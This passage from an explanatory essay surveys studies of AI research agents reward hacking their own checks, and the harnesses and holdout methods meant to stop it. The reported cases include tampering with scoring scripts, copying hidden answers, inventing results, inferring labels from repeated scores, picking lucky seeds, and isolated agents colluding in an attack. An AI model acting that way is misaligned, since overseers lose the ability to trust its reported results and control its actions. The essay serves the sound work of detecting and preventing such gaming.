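The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, M cannot honestly reach 0.75, but a sound pipeline can honestly pass a positive control. The task therefore resembles the situation of an agent whose pipeline is broken, and provides little evidence about an agent whose pipeline works. Second, the researchers put the dishonest helpers in the folder, whereas an agent running its own control would have to think of such shortcuts itself, though none is hard to think of.

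In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta had an agent write benchmarks for testing other research agents. The agent wrote the tasks, the marking scheme and, as a positive control, a reference solution that should earn a high mark. Before any other agent attempted the tasks, a harness ran the reference solution through the marking scheme, and it had to score at least 0.9. If it failed, the agent could repair the benchmark and resubmit it, up to ten times in all.

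The harness computes this score, so the agent can't just announce a pass. But the agent wrote both the solution and the marking scheme, so a pass shows only that the two agree. Language-model reviewers later found serious faults in the benchmarks. In one, the files given to the test-takers revealed the answers. In another, the file meant to contain a textbook chapter was a copy of a university's home page. These faults may have been careless mistakes, since Li and colleagues do not report that the agent gamed the check. A control can miss such faults whether or not the agent intends to cheat, because the same agent decides what counts as the right answer.

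### Testing the judges

The 17-model study relies heavily on language models to decide what counts as a hack. The researchers tested some of these judges in the second part of the study, where they told 15 of the models that they could game the scorer. The agents worked on 16 tasks whose pass marks were above the best honest baseline. They made 677 attempts, of which 505 (74.6 per cent) were confirmed hacks. A panel of three language models, which saw only the final code and the reported score, missed 33 of the 505 (6.5 per cent). In the third part, agents could revise their work after the reviewers rejected it, and more of the hacks got past the reviewers over successive rounds.

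As a negative control, the researchers also gave the three-model panel 102 submissions that complied with the rules, and it flagged none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 0 to 3.6 per cent, so the panel rarely mistakes honest work of this kind for cheating. A negative control does not show whether the panel catches cheating.

The panel flagged 472 of the 505 confirmed hacks, which is the evidence that it catches cheats. However, a separate panel of language models confirmed those hacks with the help of the agent's own account of what it had done. A hack that both panels missed would not appear in the total. If there were 50 of these, the true miss rate would be 83 out of 555, or 15 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that measuring it would require independent checks of the attempts that the confirming panel rejected.

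The 102 submissions are also not a direct check on the unprompted hacking rate of 30.5 per cent, which came from a single judge reading whole sessions. The researchers ran a smaller test on 40 whole sessions that they had selected as honest, and the three-model panel flagged two. Separate reviews of the full sessions also labelled those two as hacks, so the researchers concluded that the panel was right and counted no false alarms in the remaining 38. They may well be right, but the answer to a negative control should be known in advance, and here language models helped to decide it afterwards. Counting both sessions as false alarms would give a rate of 5 per cent.

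Even a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent could not explain a hacking rate of 30.5 per cent. The rate of only 2.9 per cent on task-specific tasks also suggests that the judge was not flagging cheating indiscriminately. The main uncertainty is about ambiguous research choices, which are more common in pipeline tasks. When the researchers re-examined the 33 hacks that their panel had missed, they found three in which the reviewers had described a legitimate improvement.

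### Two long projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a very different result with two much longer projects. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public but had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to do the research and write a paper. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version.

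The first project was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

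*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports no significant reward hacking, meaning that the agents had not hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. Before the runs, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to cherry-pick results or p-hack (try different analyses until one looks significant), and four had expected one to misreport an experiment or lie about it.

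The agents tended to drop attractive claims rather than protect them. In the personality project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned its headline claim. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for particular jobs) invented or misrepresented results on five occasions. The main agent was told to double-check their work and found the problem each time. Kirgis and colleagues later repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

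These agents also had some influence over how their own work was judged. They could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the team does not report that either agent tried to make it more lenient. The most lenient of the outside reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which is closer to choosing an easy check than to tampering with one.

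### A negative result reached too early

Some of the collaborators thought the agents had done something similar to reward hacking by settling so early on a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues did not count this as reward hacking, because they limited the term to getting a high score for a paper by deceiving the verifier with a marketable but unsupported result. Under that definition, an unimpressive null result rarely counts, however little work went into it.

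The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector could do better by using the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent's own reviewer had raised the same objection, but the agent responded to such criticism mostly by adding caveats.

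This closely resembles the easy null result described at the start, although nobody was rewarding the agent for it. The agent had to submit a paper, which may have pushed it towards writing up a failure. The agent was also open about its limitations, and Nguyen praised the paper's honesty. The collaborators' concern matters more if a developer trains agents with a reward that doesn't depend on the outcome.

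The personality paper shows how easily an agent can choose a weak check even without any reward for passing it. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and needed a manipulation check to show that the trait had become stronger. It mainly measured the share of each model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. David Africa, an author of the original paper, called the measure "weak and potentially circular", since a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its personality has changed in any broader way.

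The same agent also tested whether its changes led to harmful behaviour and found that they did not. Africa thought this was largely because the training sets were small. As a positive control, the agent could have trained a model on data already known to produce harmful behaviour, then checked whether its tests detected it.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that an analysis of 936 studies by other autonomous agents found a similar mixture of candour and overconfidence. The agents routinely corrected their own claims in public but often overstated null findings when they were evaluated only on the text of their papers. Running the code and data exposed flaws that reviewers of the text had missed.

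### Why the studies differ

The choice of model does not explain the difference. Both studies included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each model hacked at least three of the 38 short tasks.

Having a pass mark probably matters more. An agent certifying M must reach 0.75 to succeed. The agents on the long projects had the demanding goal of producing a paper worthy of a top conference, but no script would pass them for reaching a particular number, and they could finish with a negative result. Coding agents also cheated more when honest work could not pass.

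The short tasks also made shortcuts easy to take. *BAITBENCH* (Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and colleagues, 2026) likewise plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in 57.1 per cent of runs. Rates like these come from tasks designed to tempt agents. The long projects are more like ordinary research in this respect, but they had no automatic scorer to exploit, so the agents had less to gain from shortcuts.

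Instructions may have contributed, but the evidence conflicts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated before seeing any of their teammates' work. Li and colleagues used the same simple terminal set-up as the 17-model study and some tasks from the same collection. In preliminary runs, they found that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The remaining hacks were of only a few types, such as making up results and choosing the best random seed, which is a form of retrying. But in *BAITBENCH*, telling agents not to take the shortcuts barely helped. Its shortcuts lie in the data and break no stated rule, so an agent may not recognise them as cheating.

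The researchers in the two studies also had different chances of noticing a hack. On the short tasks, they could compare the agent's score with an independent evaluator's and use any large gap to decide where to look. Kirgis and colleagues had no second score, so they had to find any misconduct by reading six days of logs, with some help from AI tools.

Li and colleagues measured how well language models do this kind of reading. They collected 169 long research sessions, each containing at least one hack, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. They had inserted the hacks in 128 of the sessions themselves, so they knew where those were. The typical session had 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses hacks or flags other commands. This suggests that a search through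 long logs can miss hacks. It doesn't show how often judges miss cheating agents, because finding the exact command is harder than judging whether a session contains a hack. Kirgis and colleagues could have planted a few hacks in copies of their logs as a positive control for their search.

Two projects are also too few to rule out a substantial hacking rate. If each had the same 30.5 per cent chance of containing a hack as a short pipeline task, the chance of finding none in either would be 48 per cent. This calculation is crude, because a six-day project offers many more opportunities to cheat than a one-hour task, so finding no hacks is somewhat more informative. The team calls its findings tentative and plans to study more papers.

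If a developer rewarded agents for passing their own positive controls, a long project would gain the main thing it lacked, a number with a pass mark that the agent computes itself. How agents behave without such a number is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave with one. A more direct test would repeat one of the long projects twice, once with that reward and once without, and have outsiders run fresh controls on both finished pipelines.

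## Locking the evaluator away from the agent

The obvious remedy for an agent that grades its own work is to move the grading to a separate program that the agent can't reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much protection this gives. Its benchmark has three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each task, the agent edits code to train a better model, and a single number, such as accuracy on test data, measures its success. The script that computes this number is in the agent's folder, along with the training script and the test data.

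### Tampering and leakage

An agent can corrupt the score in two ways. It can tamper with the evaluator by changing the code that computes or reports the score, for example by replacing the accuracy calculation with a line that prints 0.99. It can also leak test data by letting the training script read the test examples or a file that reveals their labels. The scoring script then works as intended, but the score is too high because the model was trained on test data.

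In the invented probe study, the agent would be tampering if it rewrote the function that scores the nonsense-word control, and leaking if it trained the probe on the texts that the control later uses as a test.

Atinafu and Cohen detect tampering with a hash of the scoring script, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. They detect leakage by logging every file that the training script opens and noting whether it holds training or test data. The log can miss a read if the training script starts another program to do the reading. They also compare the score that the agent's script reports with the score from a reference script. Because noise can also cause a mismatch, they treat it only as supporting evidence and label a run inconclusive if a mismatch is the only sign of cheating.

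The researchers ran the tasks at four levels of protection. With no locks, the agent could edit the scoring script, and the training script could open the test data. With the scoring lock, the agent could still edit the scoring script, but the edits didn't affect the score because a harness computed it with a clean copy from outside the folder. The data lock stopped the training script from opening the test data. The last level used both locks.

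The agents used two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. For each model and level of protection, the researchers ran a scripted attacker 120 times, an agent that made no edits 120 times, and two ordinary agents 120 times each, making 3,840 runs in all. They told the ordinary agents to improve the score and said nothing about cheating. The table shows how often cheating succeeded; the rates were the same for both models.

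| Locks | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Ordinary agents' tampering | Extra running time, ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | (baseline) |
| Scoring only | 0% | 100% | 0% | about 25–31% |
| Test data only | 100% | 0% | 50% | a few per cent |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 25–31% |

Blocking one route left the other fully open. The scripted attacks are a positive control for the locks. They always worked in the unprotected folder, so the fact that they failed when both locks were on is good evidence that the locks hold against those attacks. The agent that made no edits is a negative control for the detectors, which never flagged it for cheating in 960 runs.

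The 50 per cent rate for ordinary agents is harder to interpret. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt to tamper, and each of the two agents produced half of the runs, so the rate would also be 50 per cent if one agent always edited the script and the other never did. Still, the edits tended to push the reported score above the true one.

Neither ordinary agent ever tried to leak test data. This result may not generalize beyond the two small models tested, because larger models do look for leaked answers.

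The locks added about 2 per cent to the running time when the agent left the scoring alone. They added more with the ordinary agents, which triggered more rounds of scoring and therefore more trusted checks.

### Hardening a more realistic workspace

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 larger models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. Every task has an honest solution. As is common practice, the basic set-up keeps scoring scripts and leftover files close to the agent's work.

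In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain requests. It found a folder of scoring data that the instructions did not mention and copied the answers from it. The answers were correct, so a check of the output alone would have passed them.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to train a classifier and report the classifier's performance. It read the checking script and saw that the script checked only for three numbers and a model file. It then made up three plausible numbers and saved an empty file.

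Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. As mentioned earlier, the rate of cheating was 0.6 per cent for V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. The models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. But it suggests that a developer who rewards agents for passing checks should expect more attempts to cheat than tests of other models would predict.

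Thaman then hardened the environment with four defences:

- The scoring ran outside the agent's environment, with strict rules for the format of answers.
- The agent could open only the files it needed.
- The harness checked that each step's output followed from its inputs.
- Random details in the intermediate files made them harder to forge.

Together, the defences cut the average rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent. The best single defence, the outside scoring, cut it only to 3.8 per cent. The share of tasks that agents completed correctly hardly changed (83.2 per cent before, 82.8 after), so the defences did not hinder honest work. When Thaman removed the folder of scoring data, o3 solved the log task honestly.

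Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Thaman ran so few tasks per model that a single exploit would be more than 1 per cent of the runs in a family, but the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. The published rates for the 13 models also average about 4.6 per cent, not 6.5. The decimals therefore deserve little weight, but these discrepancies are too small to explain the differences between V3 and R1-Zero or between the two environments.

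Hardening also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the possible exploits unchanged, all 13 models cheated more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. An agent in training would also have many more attempts than these finished models to find any remaining gaps.

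### Running a positive control in a trusted harness

Some research systems already keep their scoring code out of the agents' reach. In *CORAL* (2026), for instance, agents submit candidate solutions and see the scores, but can't inspect or change the code that produces them. A positive control needs more than locked scoring code, because its score is useful only if the control went through the same process as the real experiment.

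The closest published design is *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis in particle physics. The agent develops an analysis pipeline on a public, simulated dataset and hands it over. The benchmark then runs the pipeline on sealed data that its designers have injected with known results. A developer could adapt this design to a real study by also running the same pipeline on the real data.

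For the probe study, the developer would first fix the pass mark, the size of the control and the number of runs, so that the agent can't lower the mark after it sees the score. *DAGLoop* (2026), a system for automated AI research, similarly specifies each experiment's pass rule in advance and measures the treatment and its comparison group under the same settings.

The agent then submits its pipeline as code, without any results, so it can't make up a score. Reviewers are unlikely to spot an invented one. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), readers see two tables of plausible results and are asked which is real, then learn that a language model made up both.

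Asking the agent to publish its code afterwards is a weaker safeguard. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a project whose saved source files matched one another, but nothing showed that those files had produced the results, so the reviewers had to leave the claim as unverifiable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83 per cent of research systems release their code, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds and execution records that would let an outsider check a number. A harness that runs the code itself can record which version produced each score.

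Next, the harness supplies the texts for both the sarcasm study and the nonsense-word control. This stops the agent from dropping texts on which the probe is unsure, or from inventing data. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites work in which agents produced synthetic data in 55.6 per cent of runs that had too little real data, even when they could report a failure.

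The two datasets should have the same format, the same number of texts and neutral file names, to prevent special-casing by file name. Only the harness has access to the test labels, which prevents leakage. *RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for agents, goes further by loading its test data into memory and deleting the copy on disk before the submitted code runs.

The harness then runs the same pipeline on both datasets. The core of it could be as short as this:

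```python
for name in ["control", "study"]:
    train_texts, train_labels, test_texts, test_labels = data[name]
    guesses = run_in_new_container(
        pipeline, train_texts, train_labels, test_texts)
    log(pipeline_version, name, accuracy(guesses, test_labels))
```

The pipeline receives neither the test labels nor the name of the dataset. It has to record the language model's activations, match them to the labels and train a probe in the same way for the study and the control, so a fault such as scrambled labels can't affect the study without also affecting the control. Each run starts in a new container (a sealed-off copy of the working environment), so the pipeline can't carry anything over from one dataset to the other.

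The shared code has to cover every choice that affects the result. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a negative control must pass through the whole analysis, including the rules for splitting the data and selecting results. Suppose the pipeline tries a probe on each of 12 layers of the language model and reports the best score. With coin-toss labels and 200 test texts, a single layer would score about 50 per cent on average, but the best of 12 would score about 56 per cent if their errors were independent. If the control used only one layer, a best-of-12 score of 55 per cent for sarcasm would therefore look better than chance.

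The same reasoning applies to positive controls. If the agent hand-picks the layer where the nonsense word is easiest to find, the control does not test the pipeline's rule for choosing a layer for sarcasm.

Finally, the harness computes the scores and records every run, which prevents the agent from editing a score or reporting only the attempt that passed. The agent may still misquote the record when it writes its report. To catch this, the astrophysics system's validator accepts a number only if it appears in the output of an approved tool or in the user's request, or if the report says where to find it in a cited paper. The system's checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects that its developers planted to test them. Such a validator can show that a number came from a real run, but not that the agent has interpreted it correctly.

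### Letting the agent test its own work

An agent needs some way to find and fix its mistakes before the final run. Thaman's results suggest that withholding all feedback could increase cheating. In multi-step jobs, cheating jumped when the job reached a fifth step, the first that the harness graded on data the agent could not see. Thaman attributes this to agents taking more shortcuts when they can't check their own work. The pattern is only suggestive, because longer jobs also give an agent more to do and more chances to cheat.

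The developer could provide practice controls that the agent may run as often as it likes, and keep fresh ones for the final test. *RSI-Forge* similarly gives agents development tests to use while they work but doesn't return their scores on the held-out data. Withholding these scores limits retrying and stops the agent from using them to learn about the final test, since scores can reveal a good deal even when the data stay hidden.

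Isolation also creates difficulties for honest agents. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a project that trains coding agents, blocks internet access and removes the code repository's later history, because either could give the agent the official repair. The researchers graded the official repairs under the same restrictions, which made a few tasks impossible to grade. Removing those and some tasks with unrelated defects left 483 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

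In the probe study, the developer might accidentally seal the container without the language model that the pipeline needs. This fault would be particularly bad because agents often fake packages they can't install. The developer should therefore test the harness with a working pipeline before any agent uses it. The harness could also supply the language model and log each call to it, which would expose an agent that used word counts instead.

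Isolation can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate in July 2026, and that many joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### What the harness cannot settle

A harness will run a control even if it is too easy. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents built a pipeline to find 100 simulated signals that the researchers had added to simulated detector data. The signals were strong in one run and moderate in the other. Because the researchers had fixed the correct procedure in advance, they noticed that one agent had silently changed the minimum signal strength. But they acknowledge that even the moderate signals did not fully test the faint range, where a pipeline misses more. A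 high score in these runs is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline can find faint signals.

The developer of the probe study could use the series of increasingly faint signals suggested earlier and record the faintest one the pipeline finds. The agent would then report that it found no trace of sarcasm with a pipeline that could detect signals down to that strength. This is more informative than reporting only that the pipeline passed, but someone still has to judge how sarcasm compares with the planted signals.

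The harness also cannot guarantee that the pipeline treats the two datasets alike, because even with neutral file names, the pipeline can special-case control texts that are recognisable from their content.

A failed control also doesn't show a developer whether the fault lies in the idea, the code or the harness. *VERITAS* (2026), an AI system that tests hypotheses about medical images, included positive controls, which were hypotheses it should have found to be supported by the data. It assessed the evidence correctly for only 58 to 65 per cent of them, its lowest accuracy for any kind of control. The paper's explanation is that a positive control requires working code from beginning to end, with correct effect sizes and confidence intervals.

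### Experiments that are physical or too costly to repeat

A harness can run a program on fresh control data at any time, but it can't repeat a laboratory session. This limitation matters in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), where agents studied tiny defects in diamond that respond to microwave pulses. The agents derived a rule for predicting the response to some pulse sequences from measurements of others, then designed an experiment to test it.

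The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had fixed in advance, but it failed its controls, which checked that shifting the phase (the timing within the wave) of every pulse by the same amount left the response unchanged. The agent in charge ruled the run inconclusive. Another agent found that the signal had risen by 7.6 per cent during the morning and jumped by a further 2.9 per cent at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The experiment had alternated between two measurement programs, so readings that should have matched were taken at different times.

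The agents changed the procedure and kept the criteria. One short trial still failed the controls. Another, which made all the phase changes within a single program, passed them, and so did the final six-hour run. These retries were legitimate because the agents fixed a known fault between attempts and the paper reports the failures. The case also shows that the control and the real measurements need to share an instrument, a program and a stretch of time, which is the physical counterpart of sharing a code path.

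Mansouri and colleagues let the agents set and judge these controls. If a developer rewarded agents for passing them, a trusted harness would need to operate the instrument, mix the controls with the real measurements in random order, and save the raw readings before the agents saw them. Even then, the harness could not verify that samples were labeled correctly, and a later rerun would be a new experiment under new conditions.

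Some software experiments are also too expensive to repeat, such as those that train a large model from scratch. A smaller version of the control would be cheaper, but it would test only the smaller version of the pipeline. The developer could instead rerun a random share of studies and penalise any agent whose control result does not hold up. If a false pass earns one unit of reward and the harness reruns a study with probability q, cheating stops paying when the penalty is larger than

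(1 − q) / q

If one study in ten is rerun, the penalty must be more than nine times the reward. This assumes a rerun always exposes a false pass. A sound pipeline that fails the rerun by chance would get the same penalty, so the control must be large enough to make such failures very rare.

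## Automated researchers scored by a remote server

An agent that can't touch the scoring code can still learn from the scores it receives. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the correct answers on a remote server. Like the locked evaluators above, the answers were out of the agents' reach, but the agents still gamed the task.

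The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, a small language model (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) judged which of two chat replies was better, and made many mistakes. The agents had to use those judgements to train a larger model (Qwen3-4B-Base) to judge better than its teacher.

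The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (a_student − a_weak) / (a_strong − a_weak)

Here a_weak is the teacher's accuracy, a_student is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and a_strong is the larger model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the fully trained model 80, the PGR is 0.5. With a gap of 20 points, each extra point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR.

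### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the training and test data and ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox. An agent could send its predictions for the test items to the server as often as it liked, and it received a PGR each time. The agents also shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

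The 0.97 comes from a test set that the agents had consulted throughout, so some of it may be luck or overfitting. The methods' performance on other tasks is a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks but not the method itself. The best method's scores are very unlikely to come from luck alone, so it probably contains a real improvement.

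The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they read the model's own preferences too crudely, and the method relies on those preferences, so the failure is not good evidence of gaming. The two accounts differ on which idea was tried. Wen and colleagues identify a method with a PGR of 0.78, while Anthropic calls it the "most effective" one. If Wen and colleagues are right, the method that scored 0.97 has not been tried on the production system.

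### Four kinds of gaming

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, the model had to judge whether a proposed answer was right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could label the answers by counting them, without the teacher. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and which groups were more often right.

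Agents also picked lucky random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. If accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 seeds will score about 1.9 points above the average, which adds 0.09 to PGR when the gap is 20 points. Some seeds produce better models, so part of the gain can be real.

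A third method was to infer the hidden labels from the scores. An agent changed its prediction for only one test item and checked which prediction scored higher. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure of. The gain was probably small, since correcting five predictions out of 1,000 would add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, but the set-up did not limit them to five.

In the coding task, agents also wrote and ran tests to see which solutions were correct. This would be a sensible way to judge code elsewhere, but it counted as gaming here because the researchers wanted a method of learning from a weak teacher, and running the code used neither the teacher nor the student.

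Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but the team could disqualify only those it noticed.

Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and continued the same gaming. For example, inferring five labels takes only about six submissions, one for a baseline and one for each label.

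Out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ systematically from the training data, did not expose the shortcuts either. These tests used problems from a different source for mathematics and harder problems for coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well, presumably because the patterns hold there too. For example, the most common answer is likely to be right in many collections of problems. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. In a later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor also had to approve the agents' code before the agents could train a model.

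These agents were pursuing a score for their main result, and the study did not train them on it. But an agent rewarded for passing a positive control could use a version of each route. In the invented probe study, the planted nonsense word would make each text that contains it one word longer, which might be enough to identify those texts. The agent could rerun the control with new seeds, or work out the control labels from the scores. Its pipeline could also find the planted word by searching the texts for an odd string of letters, which, like the word counts described earlier, would not use the language model's activations. The harness could prevent this search by recording the activations itself and withholding the texts, but then the control would no longer test the agent's own recording step.

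### How scores leak the answers

Every score that depends on hidden answers reveals something about them. If a test has n items with two possible labels each, and the server returns exact scores, an agent can submit one set of guesses, change them one at a time, and learn every label after n + 1 submissions.

An agent can use the scores to improve its result without learning any label for certain. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many random sets of guesses, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each set kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 500 random sets, the combined guesses should score about 58 per cent, the same as a careful probe got for sarcasm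 in the earlier example, but they would score 50 per cent on new items.

Rounding the scores gives little protection unless the rounding is very coarse. The competition site Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. With 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt's proof holds for any rounding error up to about 1.6 percentage points.

Analysts can overfit to hidden answers in the same way without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a coin-toss label. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the held-out data, and built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier scored over 63 per cent on the same held-out data, although no classifier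 could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The score was inflated because the analyst used the held-out data both to choose the measurements and to test the classifier.

Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a held-out score is reliable only if the model is independent of the held-out data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the next model depends on that data. Preregistration avoids this problem by fixing the whole analysis in advance, but Hardt considers it too restrictive for most complex work. Preregistration would also stop an agent from repairing a pipeline that had failed its control.

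### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely and asks the program to check figures such as a classifier's accuracy. For each figure, the program does the following:

1. It computes the figure on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
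3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the coin-toss simulation. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The method guarantees that, until the budget runs out, every answer is probably within a chosen distance of the truth. The amount of held-out data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the analyst can ask many questions. But the budget, which limits how often the analyst can overfit, can grow at most roughly as the square of the number of held-out records. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as a limitation of the method. An agent that keeps submitting overfitted pipelines will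 use up the budget and get no more answers.

The guarantee also requires far more data than most real datasets contain. Suppose a developer wants all the answers to 100 questions to be within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten. Under the paper's formula, the developer needs about 14 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with looser settings and 10,000 records. A developer who copies those settings relies more on the simulation than on the proof.

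Their second program, SparseValidate, suits controls better because it only answers yes or no. It works because a short record of answers can't contain much information about the hidden data. Suppose a harness reports only whether the control passed, and stops at the first pass. After nine failures, the agent has learned from the control only that it failed nine times, so it could have planned its tenth pipeline from the start. If each broken pipeline has a probability p of passing by luck, the chance of any lucky pass in k runs is at most k × p, even if the harness uses the same control texts every time.

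Returning a numerical score removes this protection. A score on 200 texts can take 201 values, so nine scores can form up to 201⁹ different sequences, and the agent could choose a different tenth pipeline for each one.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. When a team submits a new model, the Ladder compares its error with the team's best so far. If the new model is better by more than a set step, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A team that makes tiny changes to its predictions therefore learns almost nothing from the scores.

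On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can produce grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels. The Ladder keeps the error to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by only about 13 per cent. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the error below the order of √(log k / n).

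Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay tests only whether the Ladder disturbs honest rankings. The evidence that it resists gaming comes from the simulated attack.

The Ladder is accurate only about the best score so far. A team doesn't learn how good a failed attempt was, which an honest agent might need to know for debugging. The simplest version also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents sharing a forum could need nine times as much data unless the server treats them as one participant.

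Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout would have stopped the shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study. Both methods protect against fitting chance patterns in a particular set of answers. Choosing the most common answer, one of those shortcuts, also works on new problems of the same kind, so by a purely statistical standard it is a good method.

### Agents that did not overfit

Repeated scoring does not always lead to overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback per task. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set, which stayed close to the researchers' measurements on separate data throughout.

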